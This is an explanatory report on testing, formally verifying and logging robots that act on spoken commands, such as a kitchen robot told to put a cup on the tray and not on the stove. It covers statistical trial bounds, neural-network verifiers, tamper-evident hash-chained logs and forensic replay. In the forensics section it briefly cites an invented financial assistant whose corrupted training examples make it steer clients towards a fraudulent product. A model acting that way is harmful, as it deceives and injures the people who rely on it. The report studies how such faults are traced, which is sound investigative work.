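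A failure monitor may not react either. The kitchen is familiar and the movement is smooth, so the VLA's internal activity can resemble its activity on training data, and successive action chunks can agree. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently ignores an instruction. SAFE is more likely to catch the error if its training included similar runs labelled as failures. If those labels recorded only whether the cup ended up on some surface without falling over, SAFE would have learned to classify a run like this as a success.

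To catch this error, a monitor has to compare the robot's actions with the person's instruction. If the system has a formula for the task, the automaton that checked the plan can also run during the movement, using camera images to determine whether on(cup, tray) or on(cup, stove) is true. It would move to Violated as soon as the cup touched the stove. For a VLA without a formula, a separate vision-language model could watch the video and judge whether the robot is following the instruction. Ma and colleagues object that such models are slow and usually recognise a failure only once it is visible. If the stove is cold, that may still be soon enough, because the robot can pick the cup up again.

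Both approaches rely on correct grounding. If the camera software that steers the arm also labels the stove "tray" for the monitor, the automaton will move to Done. A separate camera and model could produce a different label and trigger an alarm, though two models with similar training might make the same mistake. Neither approach helps if the speech recogniser dropped the word "not", because the monitor would compare the movement with the wrong order.

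## Testing and mathematical proof for learned components

A monitor or a safety filter acts only once the robot is moving. Before anyone uses the robot, developers can bound how often its learned components fail by testing them on samples. For small networks, they can also prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

### What a clean test supports

Suppose a kitchen robot carries out 300 orders without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1 per cent, that is about 5 per cent. A robot that fails more often than one time in 100 would therefore pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time, so the result supports "below 1 per cent" with 95 per cent confidence. For n clean trials, the bound follows from

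(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To bound the failure rate at one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If each trial lasts one minute, this would take a single robot seven months of working day and night. A speech recogniser or translator can process that many recordings or sentences much faster, but someone has to supply the correct answers.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. If the developers repair the fault and leave that run out of the count, they cannot claim "below 1 per cent", because the 299 clean runs tested the version with the fault.

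Most published robot tests are much smaller. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates that 10 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2 per cent for 20 successes in 20 trials.

Random sampling also provides little evidence about rare commands. If 2 per cent of orders contain a prohibition such as "not on the stove", 300 random orders will include about six. Six trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent on prohibitions, so developers need to test prohibitions separately.

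Testing the components one at a time gives a weaker result for the whole robot. If the recogniser, translator and policy each pass 300 trials, the bounds on their failure rates add up to 3 per cent, and the confidence that all three bounds hold may be only 85 per cent. Running the whole chain 300 times without a failure directly supports a failure rate below 1 per cent, though a failure would not show which component caused it. The separate tests also need realistic inputs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that an early error changes the inputs to later stages, so a translator tested only on perfect transcripts may do worse on a recogniser's output.

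### How to run the trials

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends a protocol from earlier work. The developers write down what counts as success before the first run, and somebody else scores the runs. They use image overlays to give each version of the robot the same starting scene, and mix the versions within one session so that the scorer does not know which is which. They report both counts and uncertainty. For the kitchen order, the developers would have to write down beforehand whether briefly touching the stove counts as a failure. Otherwise, they could decide after seeing the videos.

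Even reports on large tests often omit some of this information. According to the same survey, RoboArena ran hundreds of double-blind comparisons at seven institutions but did not report confidence intervals or the number of trials for each policy.

*Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 per cent takes about 356 trials per policy. Sequential tests can reduce this number by checking results as they come in and stopping once the difference is clear, with a correction for the repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends these tests to scores for partial progress. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which graded scores established a difference in 18 trials instead of 80. But a graded score can hide the error that matters here, because a robot can score well for gripping a cup and carrying it steadily even if it then sets the cup down on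 the stove instead of where it was told to.

A success rate averaged over many tasks can also hide where a robot fails. A robot with 190 successes in 200 runs of 20 tasks may have failed all ten runs of the only task that included a prohibition. Separate rates for each task would show this, but they are less precise than the average because each is based on fewer runs. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs each task ten times and warns that a single task's success rate near 50 per cent is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. With 100 runs, the uncertainty falls to about 10 points.

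The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, and robot trials often share an operator, a camera position or a morning's lighting. A common approximation for trials grouped into sessions is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each session and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten sessions of 30 trials and a correlation of 0.1, 300 trials are worth about 77, and the bound rises from 1 to about 4 per cent.

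*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of runs. If a robot handles ten new cups 30 times each without a failure, it could still fail on up to a quarter of all such cups.

### Other kitchens and simulated ones

The same reasoning applies to the number of kitchens tested. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as its average over a specified distribution of real environments. Three hundred trials in one kitchen sample its orders and cup positions, but only one kitchen. Another kitchen may have a glass hob that looks like a tray. To support the claim that a robot works in 99 per cent of homes, developers would need to see no failures in about 300 homes chosen at random.

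Nobody is likely to do that for every version of a robot. In *The Robot Data Factory*, Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) criticise existing datasets and benchmarks for relying on single platforms and static test settings. They have built three physical test areas, including a home, where outside researchers can have their software tested on shared robots under the same conditions. They want other laboratories to add compatible areas, which would help with the problem of testing in a single kitchen.

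Simulation makes trials cheap, but its errors do not average out. If the simulated cup never slips, a million simulated runs will not reveal how often the real one does. Developers can estimate the difference by running some scenes both ways:

estimated real success = simulated success + average of (real result − simulated result)

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenes. The developers also run the real robot in 50 of those scenes. It succeeds in 39 of them, while the simulated robot succeeded in 45. The difference of 6 in 50 gives a correction of −12 points, which lowers the estimate from 90 to 78 per cent.

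The 50 real runs alone would give the same estimate, with an uncertainty of about 11 points either way. Adding the simulation reduces this to about 9 points if the simulated and real results differ in only six scenes. If they differ in ten scenes (eight in which only the simulation succeeded and two in which only the robot did), the uncertainty is about 12 points, so the simulation has not helped. An auditor should therefore ask how often the two results agree scene by scene, because similar averages can hide many opposite results.

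Li and colleagues still list standardised evaluation and transfer from simulation to the real world among the open problems for VLAs. Yang and colleagues call for validation both in simulation and in the real world, and for monitoring once the robot is in use.

### How a proof works

Neural-network verification can cover inputs that nobody has tested. An engineer specifies an input region, such as a range of distances, and an output property, such as a maximum speed. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output with that property. It may instead find a counterexample, an input whose output violates the property, or run out of time.

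Take a tiny network that limits how fast a gripper may approach a hot stove. Its input d is the distance in centimetres. It has two hidden units, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, and one output unit:

h₁ = max(0, d − 10)

h₂ = max(0, d − 12)

speed limit = 2h₁ − 2h₂

The engineer wants to prove that the limit never exceeds 5 centimetres a second when d is between 10 and 14. Bound propagation works out the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 4, and h₂ between 0 and 2. The speed limit therefore lies between

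2 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4 and 2 × 4 − 2 × 0 = 8

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the upper bound of 8 is more than 5. That bound combines h₁ = 4, which requires a distance of 14, with h₂ = 0, which requires a distance of at most 12. These values cannot occur together, but simple ranges do not record that both units depend on the same distance.

A verifier can solve this by splitting the region where h₂ switches on. Between 10 and 12 centimetres, h₂ is zero and the speed limit is 2(d − 10), which is at most 4. Between 12 and 14, both units are on and

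speed limit = 2(d − 10) − 2(d − 12) = 4

The limit never exceeds 4, so the property holds for every distance in the region, including the infinitely many that testing would miss. If the engineer had asked for a maximum of 3, the verifier could have returned d = 12 as a counterexample.

Splitting a unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check individually. Verifiers therefore use tighter bounds to rule out most cases together. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes shapes called zonotopes and polyhedra, which capture some of the relations between units that simple ranges lose. These shapes need more computation than ranges, and simplifying them to save time loosens the bounds again.

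### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. The table shows its results on seven sets of problems.

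| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

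The drone and taxiing controllers are the closest to robotics. For the drone, the task was to prove that the controller brings it back to a stable state. The researchers had replaced the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proof covers that network rather than the actual physics. The taxiing controller steers by camera images, which a second network generates from four numbers. Verifying the two networks together is much easier than covering every possible image, but the proof applies only to images the generator can produce.

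Network size is only part of the difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the image transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16 and left 77 of the transformers' 200 unsolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound, and their test set was also harder because α,β-CROWN's developers, who designed it, had removed the easy cases. VLAs are built around transformers, and OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 90,000 times as many as the image transformers.

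The proved regions can also be very small. For indoor object recognition, the verifiers checked whether a network still recognised an object after camera movements such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Bumping the kitchen table would probably move the camera much further.

An image classifier also makes only one decision, whereas each movement a VLA makes changes the next image it receives. To prove that the cup never touches the stove, a verifier would have to follow every possible movement through a model of the kitchen at each step until the task ended. Li and colleagues describe guarantees for whole robot movements as an open problem.

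Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 had at least one result marked as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample, including one from α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, although it had ten incorrect results elsewhere. The transformer problems' designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining problems may therefore not expose false proofs. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

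Rounding can produce contradictory answers even when no verifier has an obvious bug. On 50 problems about a car's cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while two other verifiers each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN's results must conflict with each of the others' on at least one problem. The organisers penalised none of them, probably because they tolerate counterexamples that miss the required output by up to 0.0001. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as 4.9 centimetres a second instead of 5.

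### Why nobody can prove that a robot understands

Larger and faster verifiers would still need an input region and an output property, and for spoken orders both are hard to state.

A small numerical region around a recording contains the same words with slightly different noise, but not another person saying "Leave the stove alone and set the cup on the tray". The transcripts "tray, not on the stove" and "tray, then on the stove" differ by one word but mean different things, while two good paraphrases may share almost no words.

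The sentence classifier in the table came from an attempt to solve this. For each sentence, its designers generated paraphrases, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then tried to prove that the classifier gave every point in the box the same label. It succeeded for 418 of 1,080 boxes, or 39 per cent.

Even those 418 proofs do not cover every paraphrase. A box contains only the wordings that somebody generated and whatever lies between them, so a new paraphrase could fall outside it. The box could also contain a sentence with the opposite meaning. With two numbers per sentence instead of 30, paraphrases at (1, 1) and (5, 5) would give a box that includes (4, 2), which might be the position of such a sentence. Counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence.

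The output property is harder to specify, because "the robot does what the speaker meant" is not a condition on numbers. To verify a translator, engineers would need the correct formula for every order a person might give, and a program that could supply those formulas would already be the translator they need. They could use a second language model to check the formulas, but a proof would then show only that the two models' outputs agree.

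### Small proofs around a large model

Engineers can prove something about the robot without proving anything about the VLA if they put a small verified component between the VLA and the motors, much like the safety filters described earlier. In the stove example, the robot would use the VLA's approach speed or the tiny network's limit, whichever was lower. At 10 centimetres or less, both hidden units are zero and so is the limit. The commanded approach speed is then zero whatever the VLA outputs, provided that the measured distance is correct. Real components of this kind could have thousands of parameters, and current verifiers could still check them.

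A verified component can also screen inputs before they reach the large model, as the sentence-classifier paper suggests. For example, a small classifier could detect prohibitions and make the robot ask for confirmation. With a proof rate of 39 per cent, however, its developers would still have to rely mostly on tests.

This is probably the best use of proof for current robots, because many serious hazards depend on distance, speed or force, which engineers can state as numbers. Such a proof does not show that the robot will move the cup to the tray. Evidence for that has to come from trials.

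### Testing again after an update

A test result or a proof applies only to the version that the developers examined. If they retrain the VLA, 300 failure-free trials of the old version do not count towards the new one. The average success rate can stay the same even if individual behaviours change, for example if the new version handles mugs better but ignores "not" more often. Changes outside the network matter too. *Physical AI* notes that changing the control rate or the number of past images alters the system under evaluation. A robot that uses a language model over the internet may change without any update to the robot itself.

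Developers can reuse some of the old evidence for a recogniser or translator by running recorded inputs through the old and new versions. Suppose the old version's failure rate was below 1 per cent, and the two versions give identical outputs on 30,000 randomly chosen commands. By the 3/n rule, they differ on fewer than 0.01 per cent of such commands, so the new version's failure rate is below 1.01 per cent, with a combined confidence of at least 90 per cent. This works less well for a policy, because once the new version moves the robot differently, the camera images it would receive are no longer those in the recording.

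A proof depends on the network's exact weights, so developers have to run the verifier again after changing a verified network. The verifier may then fail to find a proof, even if the network behaves exactly as before. One set of competition problems includes networks rewritten to be harder to verify while giving the same outputs. But a proof about a separate speed limiter remains valid when developers replace the VLA, as long as the limiter, its inputs and the way its output reaches the motors stay the same.

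Trials of the whole robot still have to be repeated. At one minute per order, 300 trials take five hours, which a developer could manage for every monthly update. The 300,000 trials needed for a bound of one in 100,000 would take a single robot seven months, and that version would be out of date by then.

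## Keeping a record from which an error can be traced

Three hundred trials can show how often a robot fails, but to find out why it put a particular cup on the stove, an auditor needs the trace of that command. The robot has to save the trace while carrying out the command, because much of the data passed between its components disappears within seconds.

### What to save at each step

| Step | Entries |
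|---|---|
| Speech | Recording, transcript, alternative transcripts, confidence scores, identified speaker, any read-back and reply |
| Task | Formula or command, values the model filled in itself, the full text sent to the language model |
| Grounding | Camera image, label and position of each object, confidence in each label |
| Plan | Plan before and after any edit, rules applied, verdict of each check, map used |
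| Policy | Exact images and instruction the network received, random seed, raw movements |
| Filter and motors | Filtered movements, measured distances, joint positions, motor currents, grip force |
| Every step | Command identifier, time, versions of models, prompts, settings and software |

The identifier links a movement to the order that caused it, which matters when someone gives two orders within ten seconds. Synchronised clocks matter just as much. Suppose the speaker says "stop" 0.2 seconds before the gripper releases the cup, but the microphone's computer runs 0.4 seconds fast. The log will place the word 0.2 seconds after the release, and the robot will seem to have had no chance to react. Developers can synchronise the clocks and log any remaining difference.

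To trace a grounding error, an auditor often needs more than the final label. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory robot whose log also includes the recognition methods it tried and the low confidence that made it switch between them. The robot simulates the expected result of an action and compares it with the camera image taken afterwards. In the kitchen, if the simulated image showed the cup on the tray and the real one did not, the auditor could start the search at the time of that mismatch.

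Images take up nearly all the storage. Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, recorded a simulated hospital robot and list the size and frequency of each kind of message. For the camera, this gives

25.57 images per second × 1.037 MB ≈ 26.5 MB per second

The laser scans, maps, positions and speed commands add only about 1.1 MB per second. One hour of recording would fill about 99 GB in total. An hour of uncompressed speech, at 16,000 two-byte samples per second, takes about 0.1 GB.

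A kitchen robot can record only while it carries out commands. For 40 commands of 30 seconds each, it needs about 33 GB a day at the hospital robot's rates. Video compression would greatly reduce that, but it also changes the pixels, and a network may output a different movement for a slightly different image. It is better to save the exact images the network received. For two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, 15 times a second, the daily total is 5.4 GB. The robot can overwrite each recording after a few weeks unless somebody has reported that command.

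### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, to continuously record sensor data and relevant internal data. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it.

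Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such a recorder in 2022, for social robots, which work among people. It describes a device or software module that securely records what the robot sensed, what its motors did and the decisions made by its control software. For a robot built around a VLA, the decisions are the difficult part because each may be only a list of joint speeds, so the recorder must also store the network's inputs, version and random seed.

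The same research group planned to stage accidents with a care robot, a toy robot and a driverless car, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021), Webb, Winfield and others report witness interviews they held online. Participants worked through a scenario in which a person came to harm near a robot that might have malfunctioned. They said what they would do and speculated about what had happened.

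Witnesses can supply information that no sensor records, such as whether someone moved the tray a minute earlier or what the speaker meant by "not on the stove". Staging an accident is a reasonable way to find out whether an investigation is feasible. It is weaker evidence that the recorder holds enough data, because the organisers choose the fault and may choose one that the recorder happens to capture.

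### One spoken command from start to finish

*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) documents how a real four-legged robot carried out a spoken request to check an office storage area. The robot saved 8 seconds of sound and the transcript, walked a route of about 18 metres, turned on the spot and took eight photographs. A vision-language model generated a report that boxes were blocking a passage. The robot sent the report and four of the photographs to a group chat, walked back and spoke the result. The whole exchange took 271 seconds.

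One mission identifier links these stages. The log also contains checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file changes. The transcript in the mission record has the same checksum as the recogniser's output, and the checksums of all eight photographs also match. An auditor can therefore establish that the robot acted on this transcript and that the report describes these photographs.

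Matching checksums do not show that the transcript is correct, so someone still has to listen to the recording. The arrival errors of 11 and 17 centimetres come from the robot's own estimate of its position, which nobody checked against an external measurement. The log records that the loudspeaker finished playing the result, but not that anyone heard it. This was a single mission, described by the robot's developers.

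A second walk shows why the log needs to record the history of a task as well as its end. The robot had to follow a circuit and return to its starting point. It began 23 centimetres from the goal, within the 40-centimetre tolerance, so a program that checked only the distance could have reported success before the robot moved. Wang and colleagues' software also required evidence that the robot had left and come back. An auditor would need the same kind of history to find out that a cup had rested on the stove on its way to the tray.

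Wang and colleagues also separate a component's report that it has finished from the evidence that it did. The program that verifies a step does not receive the planner's conclusions. Even if the planner has recorded "the cup is on the tray", the verifier needs an image or a measurement to confirm it.

### Detecting changes to the log

A manufacturer facing a claim for damages might be tempted to edit the log. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues make such edits detectable with a chain of hashes. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can practically construct a different message with the same value. Each new hash covers the current message and the previous hash:

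h₀ = hash(32 random bytes)

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁ followed by message i)

Suppose message 3 is the transcript without "not", and someone later inserts the word. This changes h₃ and therefore every later hash. An auditor who has an old copy of the last hash will find that it no longer matches. The copy must be kept where the manufacturer cannot alter it. Otherwise the manufacturer could edit the message, recalculate the chain and replace the copy. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues therefore send the hashes to a blockchain, a record copied across many computers that no single party can easily rewrite. Their 108 test runs used a simulated robot and a simulated blockchain.

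Storing hashes to protect the record made the recorder lose some messages. Compared with recording without hashes, it lost less than 5 per cent of messages when it stored one hash for every 100, and less than 10 per cent with one for every 50. With one for every 10, losses could exceed 30 per cent for data arriving about 100 times a second or faster. Processor load hardly changed, and network traffic stayed below 0.2 MB per second.

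The algorithm in Fernández-Becerra and colleagues' paper saves computation by adding only every hundredth message to the chain, so someone could alter the 99 in between without breaking it. For the camera, those messages cover about four seconds of images, long enough to set a cup down. The robot could instead add every message to the chain and publish only the latest hash, perhaps once a minute. That would take more computation, and the researchers did not test it.

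A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it. If the recogniser dropped "not", the chain will protect the wrong transcript. It will also protect an entry in which the stove is mislabelled as a "tray", or a timestamp from an inaccurate clock. The chain also can't reveal a message that the recorder never received.

### Recomputing a command from the log

For some components, an auditor can go further and recalculate the output. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that injects the retina with a needle. A neural network receives 48 numbers about the needle and the eye and proposes a movement. Fixed rules then turn the proposal into a command. For example, once the needle is lined up with its entry point, the rules remove all sideways motion, and in the last 35 micrometres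 they stop the needle from advancing.

The log records the network's input, its proposal, the result of each rule and the final command. A separate program reran the network and the rules on the logged inputs and compared each result with the log. All 96,350 commands from 500 simulated operations matched exactly.

The program also recalculated commands with one rule switched off. The command changed in the predicted direction in 1,996 cases where the rule had been limiting the needle, and stayed the same in 3,139 cases where the rule should have made no difference. An auditor could use this method to find out whether a kitchen robot's speed limit had affected a particular movement, but not how the rest of the task would have gone without the limit, because each test covers only one command.

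You et al. deliberately introduced 2,496 rule violations and tested whether they could tell which rule had been broken. They could never tell from the outcome alone. They could tell in 44.2 per cent of cases from the final command, and in every case from the full trace. Real faults are probably less clear-cut than inserted ones, but the comparison supports saving the intermediate steps as well as the joint commands.

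This controller involves no speech or language. Its rules are fixed, whereas a kitchen robot might rely on a VLA and a language model in another company's data centre. Even an exact match confirms only that the network made a certain proposal from certain inputs, not why it did so.

### Why a replay can give a different result

One reason is deliberate randomness. Some VLAs start from random numbers, and many language models pick each token partly at random, so an exact replay needs the seed and all the settings. If the model runs on another company's computers, the developer may not be able to set a seed.

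Computer arithmetic can also change the result. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can matter. With only three significant digits,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first sum, 100.4 rounds to 100 twice. Real processors keep more digits, but different processor models may add the same numbers in a different order, and a network performs billions of additions. The resulting differences are usually harmless, but they can change a close choice between "tray" and "stove". Similarly, Schön and colleagues' translators sometimes produced different formulas on different computers.

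Alt and colleagues save the robot's software in containers, packages that include the exact version of every program, and claim that these run identically on different hardware. Containers do prevent the common problem of someone having updated a library since the accident. But they do not control the order in which a processor adds numbers, so the claim is probably too strong for large neural networks.

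Errors in cloud models are even harder to trace. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out that a provider may update or retire a model without notice between an incident and its investigation. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an output and the exact model, settings and stored data that produced it, which they say the field still lacks.

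Developers can reduce the damage by saving every answer from the cloud model. If the log contains the formula the model returned, an auditor can feed it to the planner and replay everything after that point. But the auditor can no longer find out whether the model would repeat the mistake, or whether different wording would have prevented it.

Wang and colleagues can reconstruct from their log how far a task had progressed, but to replay a model's choices they would also need its full input, the options it had, its settings and its random numbers. They have not yet captured all of this throughout their system.

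### The cup on the stove

Suppose a person says, "Put the cup on the tray, not on the stove", and the robot leaves the cup on the stove. The robot has a speech recogniser, a translator that turns the command into a formula, a camera system that labels objects, and a planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) carries out each step of the plan. The table lists each possible fault and the log entry that distinguishes it from the others.

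| Fault | Decisive entry | Correction to test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost "not" | The word is audible in the recording but missing from the transcript | Restore the word |
| Wrong formula | The transcript is complete, but the formula does not ban on(cup, stove) | Add the ban |
| Wrong object | The formula is right, but in the saved image the label "tray" is on the stove | Move the label |
| Bad plan | The labels are right, but a step of the plan puts the cup on the stove | Replace the step |
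| Policy ignored its instruction | The VLA received "put the cup on the tray", but its raw movements lead to the stove | Change the instruction and compare the movements |

If the raw movements lead to the tray but the filtered ones do not, the safety filter changed the destination. If both lead to the tray but the joint sensors show the gripper over the stove, the fault is in the motors or the calibration.

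One early fault usually makes several later entries look wrong. If the recogniser drops "not", the formula may require the cup to go to the stove and the plan will include that step, even though the translator and the planner both worked correctly. The auditor should start with the first wrong entry, correct it and rerun the steps that follow. If the new formula contains the ban and the new plan avoids the stove, the lost word explains those errors.

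The fifth fault needs a different test because the record contains no wrong entry before the movement that could be corrected. Rerunning the VLA with other instructions, as described earlier, shows whether the words affected the movement. Explaining where the movement came from would require causal tests inside the network.

Testing each correction separately can hide the causes of an accident when there are two faults. Suppose the recogniser lost the word "not" and the VLA also carries every cup to the stove regardless of the plan. If the auditor restores only the missing word, the VLA still takes the cup to the stove. If the auditor instead replaces only the VLA with a simple controller that follows the plan, the cup still goes to the stove because the plan sends it there. Both faults then appear irrelevant, although either was enough to cause the accident. Testing every combination of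 corrections to five steps would take 2⁵ = 32 tests, whereas correcting the steps in order and keeping each correction takes at most five rounds.

To find out where the cup would have ended up, an auditor needs complete runs with several seeds, in a simulator or the real kitchen, as in the instruction tests. If the cup lands on the stove in 18 of 20 runs with the faulty transcript and in 1 of 20 with the corrected one, the missing word very probably caused the accident. A single run with each transcript would be much weaker evidence.

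The trace may also show that a check failed to catch the original error. If the robot read the order back without "not" and the speaker confirmed it, or if a plan checker had been switched off, the repair should cover that check as well.

### Where robot software goes wrong

*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 885 bugs from 80 projects that use AI to control a robot's body. Crashes were the most frequent symptom (170 cases), followed by display errors (136), unreliable output from the AI component (104), abnormal movements (89) and programs that stopped responding (88). The text gives a total of 316 for symptoms specific to such robots, but the table adds up to 348, so small differences between the categories mean little.

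Liao and colleagues trace most of the bug causes specific to these robots to the AI component's reasoning and decisions. They also found that many of these causes produce compound bugs, which are harder to identify, so there is good reason to keep checking the record after finding the first wrong entry.

Given the number of crashes, a sixth possible explanation for the cup is that the planner had the robot put it on the stove temporarily, and the software crashed before the robot could move it again. The trace should therefore include error messages and a regular signal from each program, so that an auditor can see which program stopped first.

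These figures count bug reports, not accidents, and a display error is easier to notice than a wrong formula. The researchers also kept only bugs that they could reproduce or whose reports showed the reproduction in images or video. Faults that appear only once, which are the hardest for an auditor, are therefore probably missing.

### Asking a language model to read the log

Gigabytes of log entries are too much for a person to read, so it is tempting to use a language model to help. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues filtered their robot's log and had a small model, Llama 2, answer questions about it, such as how many goals the robot had reached and why it had changed its route. They asked 16 questions about each of three scenarios and repeated the set six times. A second language model judged about 75 per cent or more of the answers correct in every scenario.

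The errors could mislead an investigation. In the simplest scenario, only a little over half of the answers about particular goals and locations were correct. In the hardest one, the model's answers sometimes omitted that the robot had abandoned a goal. Newer models would probably do better, but an auditor should still use the answers only to find entries worth checking, because an answer such as "The robot put the cup on the stove because the tray was full" can sound plausible even if the log contains no image of a full tray.

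### Investigators with partial access

Few investigators will have the complete trace. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish between people who have the model and its training data, people who have only the logs and settings of the system that uses it, and people who can observe only the inputs and outputs. In the kitchen, these could be the VLA's developer, the company that built it into a robot, and an investigator hired by the owner.

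Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the assistant can rule out some other causes from its logs. An outside regulator can show that the assistant behaves badly, but cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs. By then the provider has also replaced the model. The paper proposes a procedure but does not test it on real investigations.

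They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The network's internal activity disappears first, followed by the full text or images it received, data in transit between programs, and the computer's memory. Logs last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest. The provider usually holds the durable evidence, whereas the people who first notice an accident can often reach the short-lived evidence only if the robot was already saving it.

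After an accident, the owner should stop the robot from installing updates or overwriting its storage, and avoid restarting it until someone has copied the memory and logs. The owner should also ask the manufacturer straight away for the exact model version.

An investigator without logs can still repeat the order, move the tray or change the wording, and count the results. If the robot puts the cup on the stove in 15 of 20 runs, it has a fault that could explain the accident. But if the owner's robot has been updated since the accident, 20 good runs do not show that the old version worked correctly. The report should give the version tested and state what the investigator could not examine.

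### Who may read recordings from a home

The most useful entries for an auditor are often the most private. A recording of an order may include a phone call in the background, and the camera may capture a child or a letter on the counter. The record also includes visitors and carers, who did not buy the robot. Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair arm limits the problem by sending no sound to its language model before the wake phrase. The warehouse robot posts photographs to a group chat, which would be unsuitable in a kitchen.

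Keeping only the transcript would protect the speaker's voice, but it would destroy the audio, the only record that can reveal that the transcript dropped a "not". Blurring the images could similarly hide a label on the wrong object. A better compromise is to keep full recordings of commands for a short time, encrypted on the robot, and delete them automatically unless someone reports a problem or the law requires longer storage.

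Access can be divided the same way as the trace. An engineer investigating a weak grip needs motor currents and perhaps images of the gripper, but no sound. An accident investigator may need everything recorded for one command, but nothing else from that week. The robot should log who opened which entry.

Neither the manufacturer nor the owner should have sole control over who reads the recordings. The manufacturer may be responsible for the accident, or the owner may have left the burner on and want to hide it. One solution is to encrypt the recordings so that reading them requires the consent of both the owner and an independent body. If they disagree, a court may have to decide.

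Deletion can conflict with the chain of hashes, because an auditor needs the original message to recalculate the next link. Developers can avoid this by including only the message's hash in the chain:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁ followed by hash(message i))

The robot can then delete the recording and keep its hash, so the auditor can still check the rest of the chain. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues publish only hashes, but even a hash can reveal a short command. Someone who suspects that the order was "put the cup on the stove" can compute the hash of that sentence and compare it with the published one. Adding a secret random number to each message before hashing prevents anyone from confirming a guess this way, as long as the robot deletes the number along with the recording.

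## What laws and standards require to be recorded

The law partly determines how long a robot's records must be kept. The main European rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for new machines. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French organisation for occupational risks.

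A robot arm in a restaurant kitchen is clearly a machine in this sense, but an arm for a private home may not be covered. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and lawyers could argue about whether an arm that carries cups counts as one. It also excludes machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories.

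### Five years for software versions, one year for safety decisions

Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III contains two recording duties. Every machine's control system must allow a log of interventions and of the safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. If, in March 2027, a manufacturer updates the software that keeps the gripper away from a hot stove, the log must still show the update in early 2032.

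The other duty applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. They must record data on how their software-based safety systems make decisions, and keep it for one year after collection.

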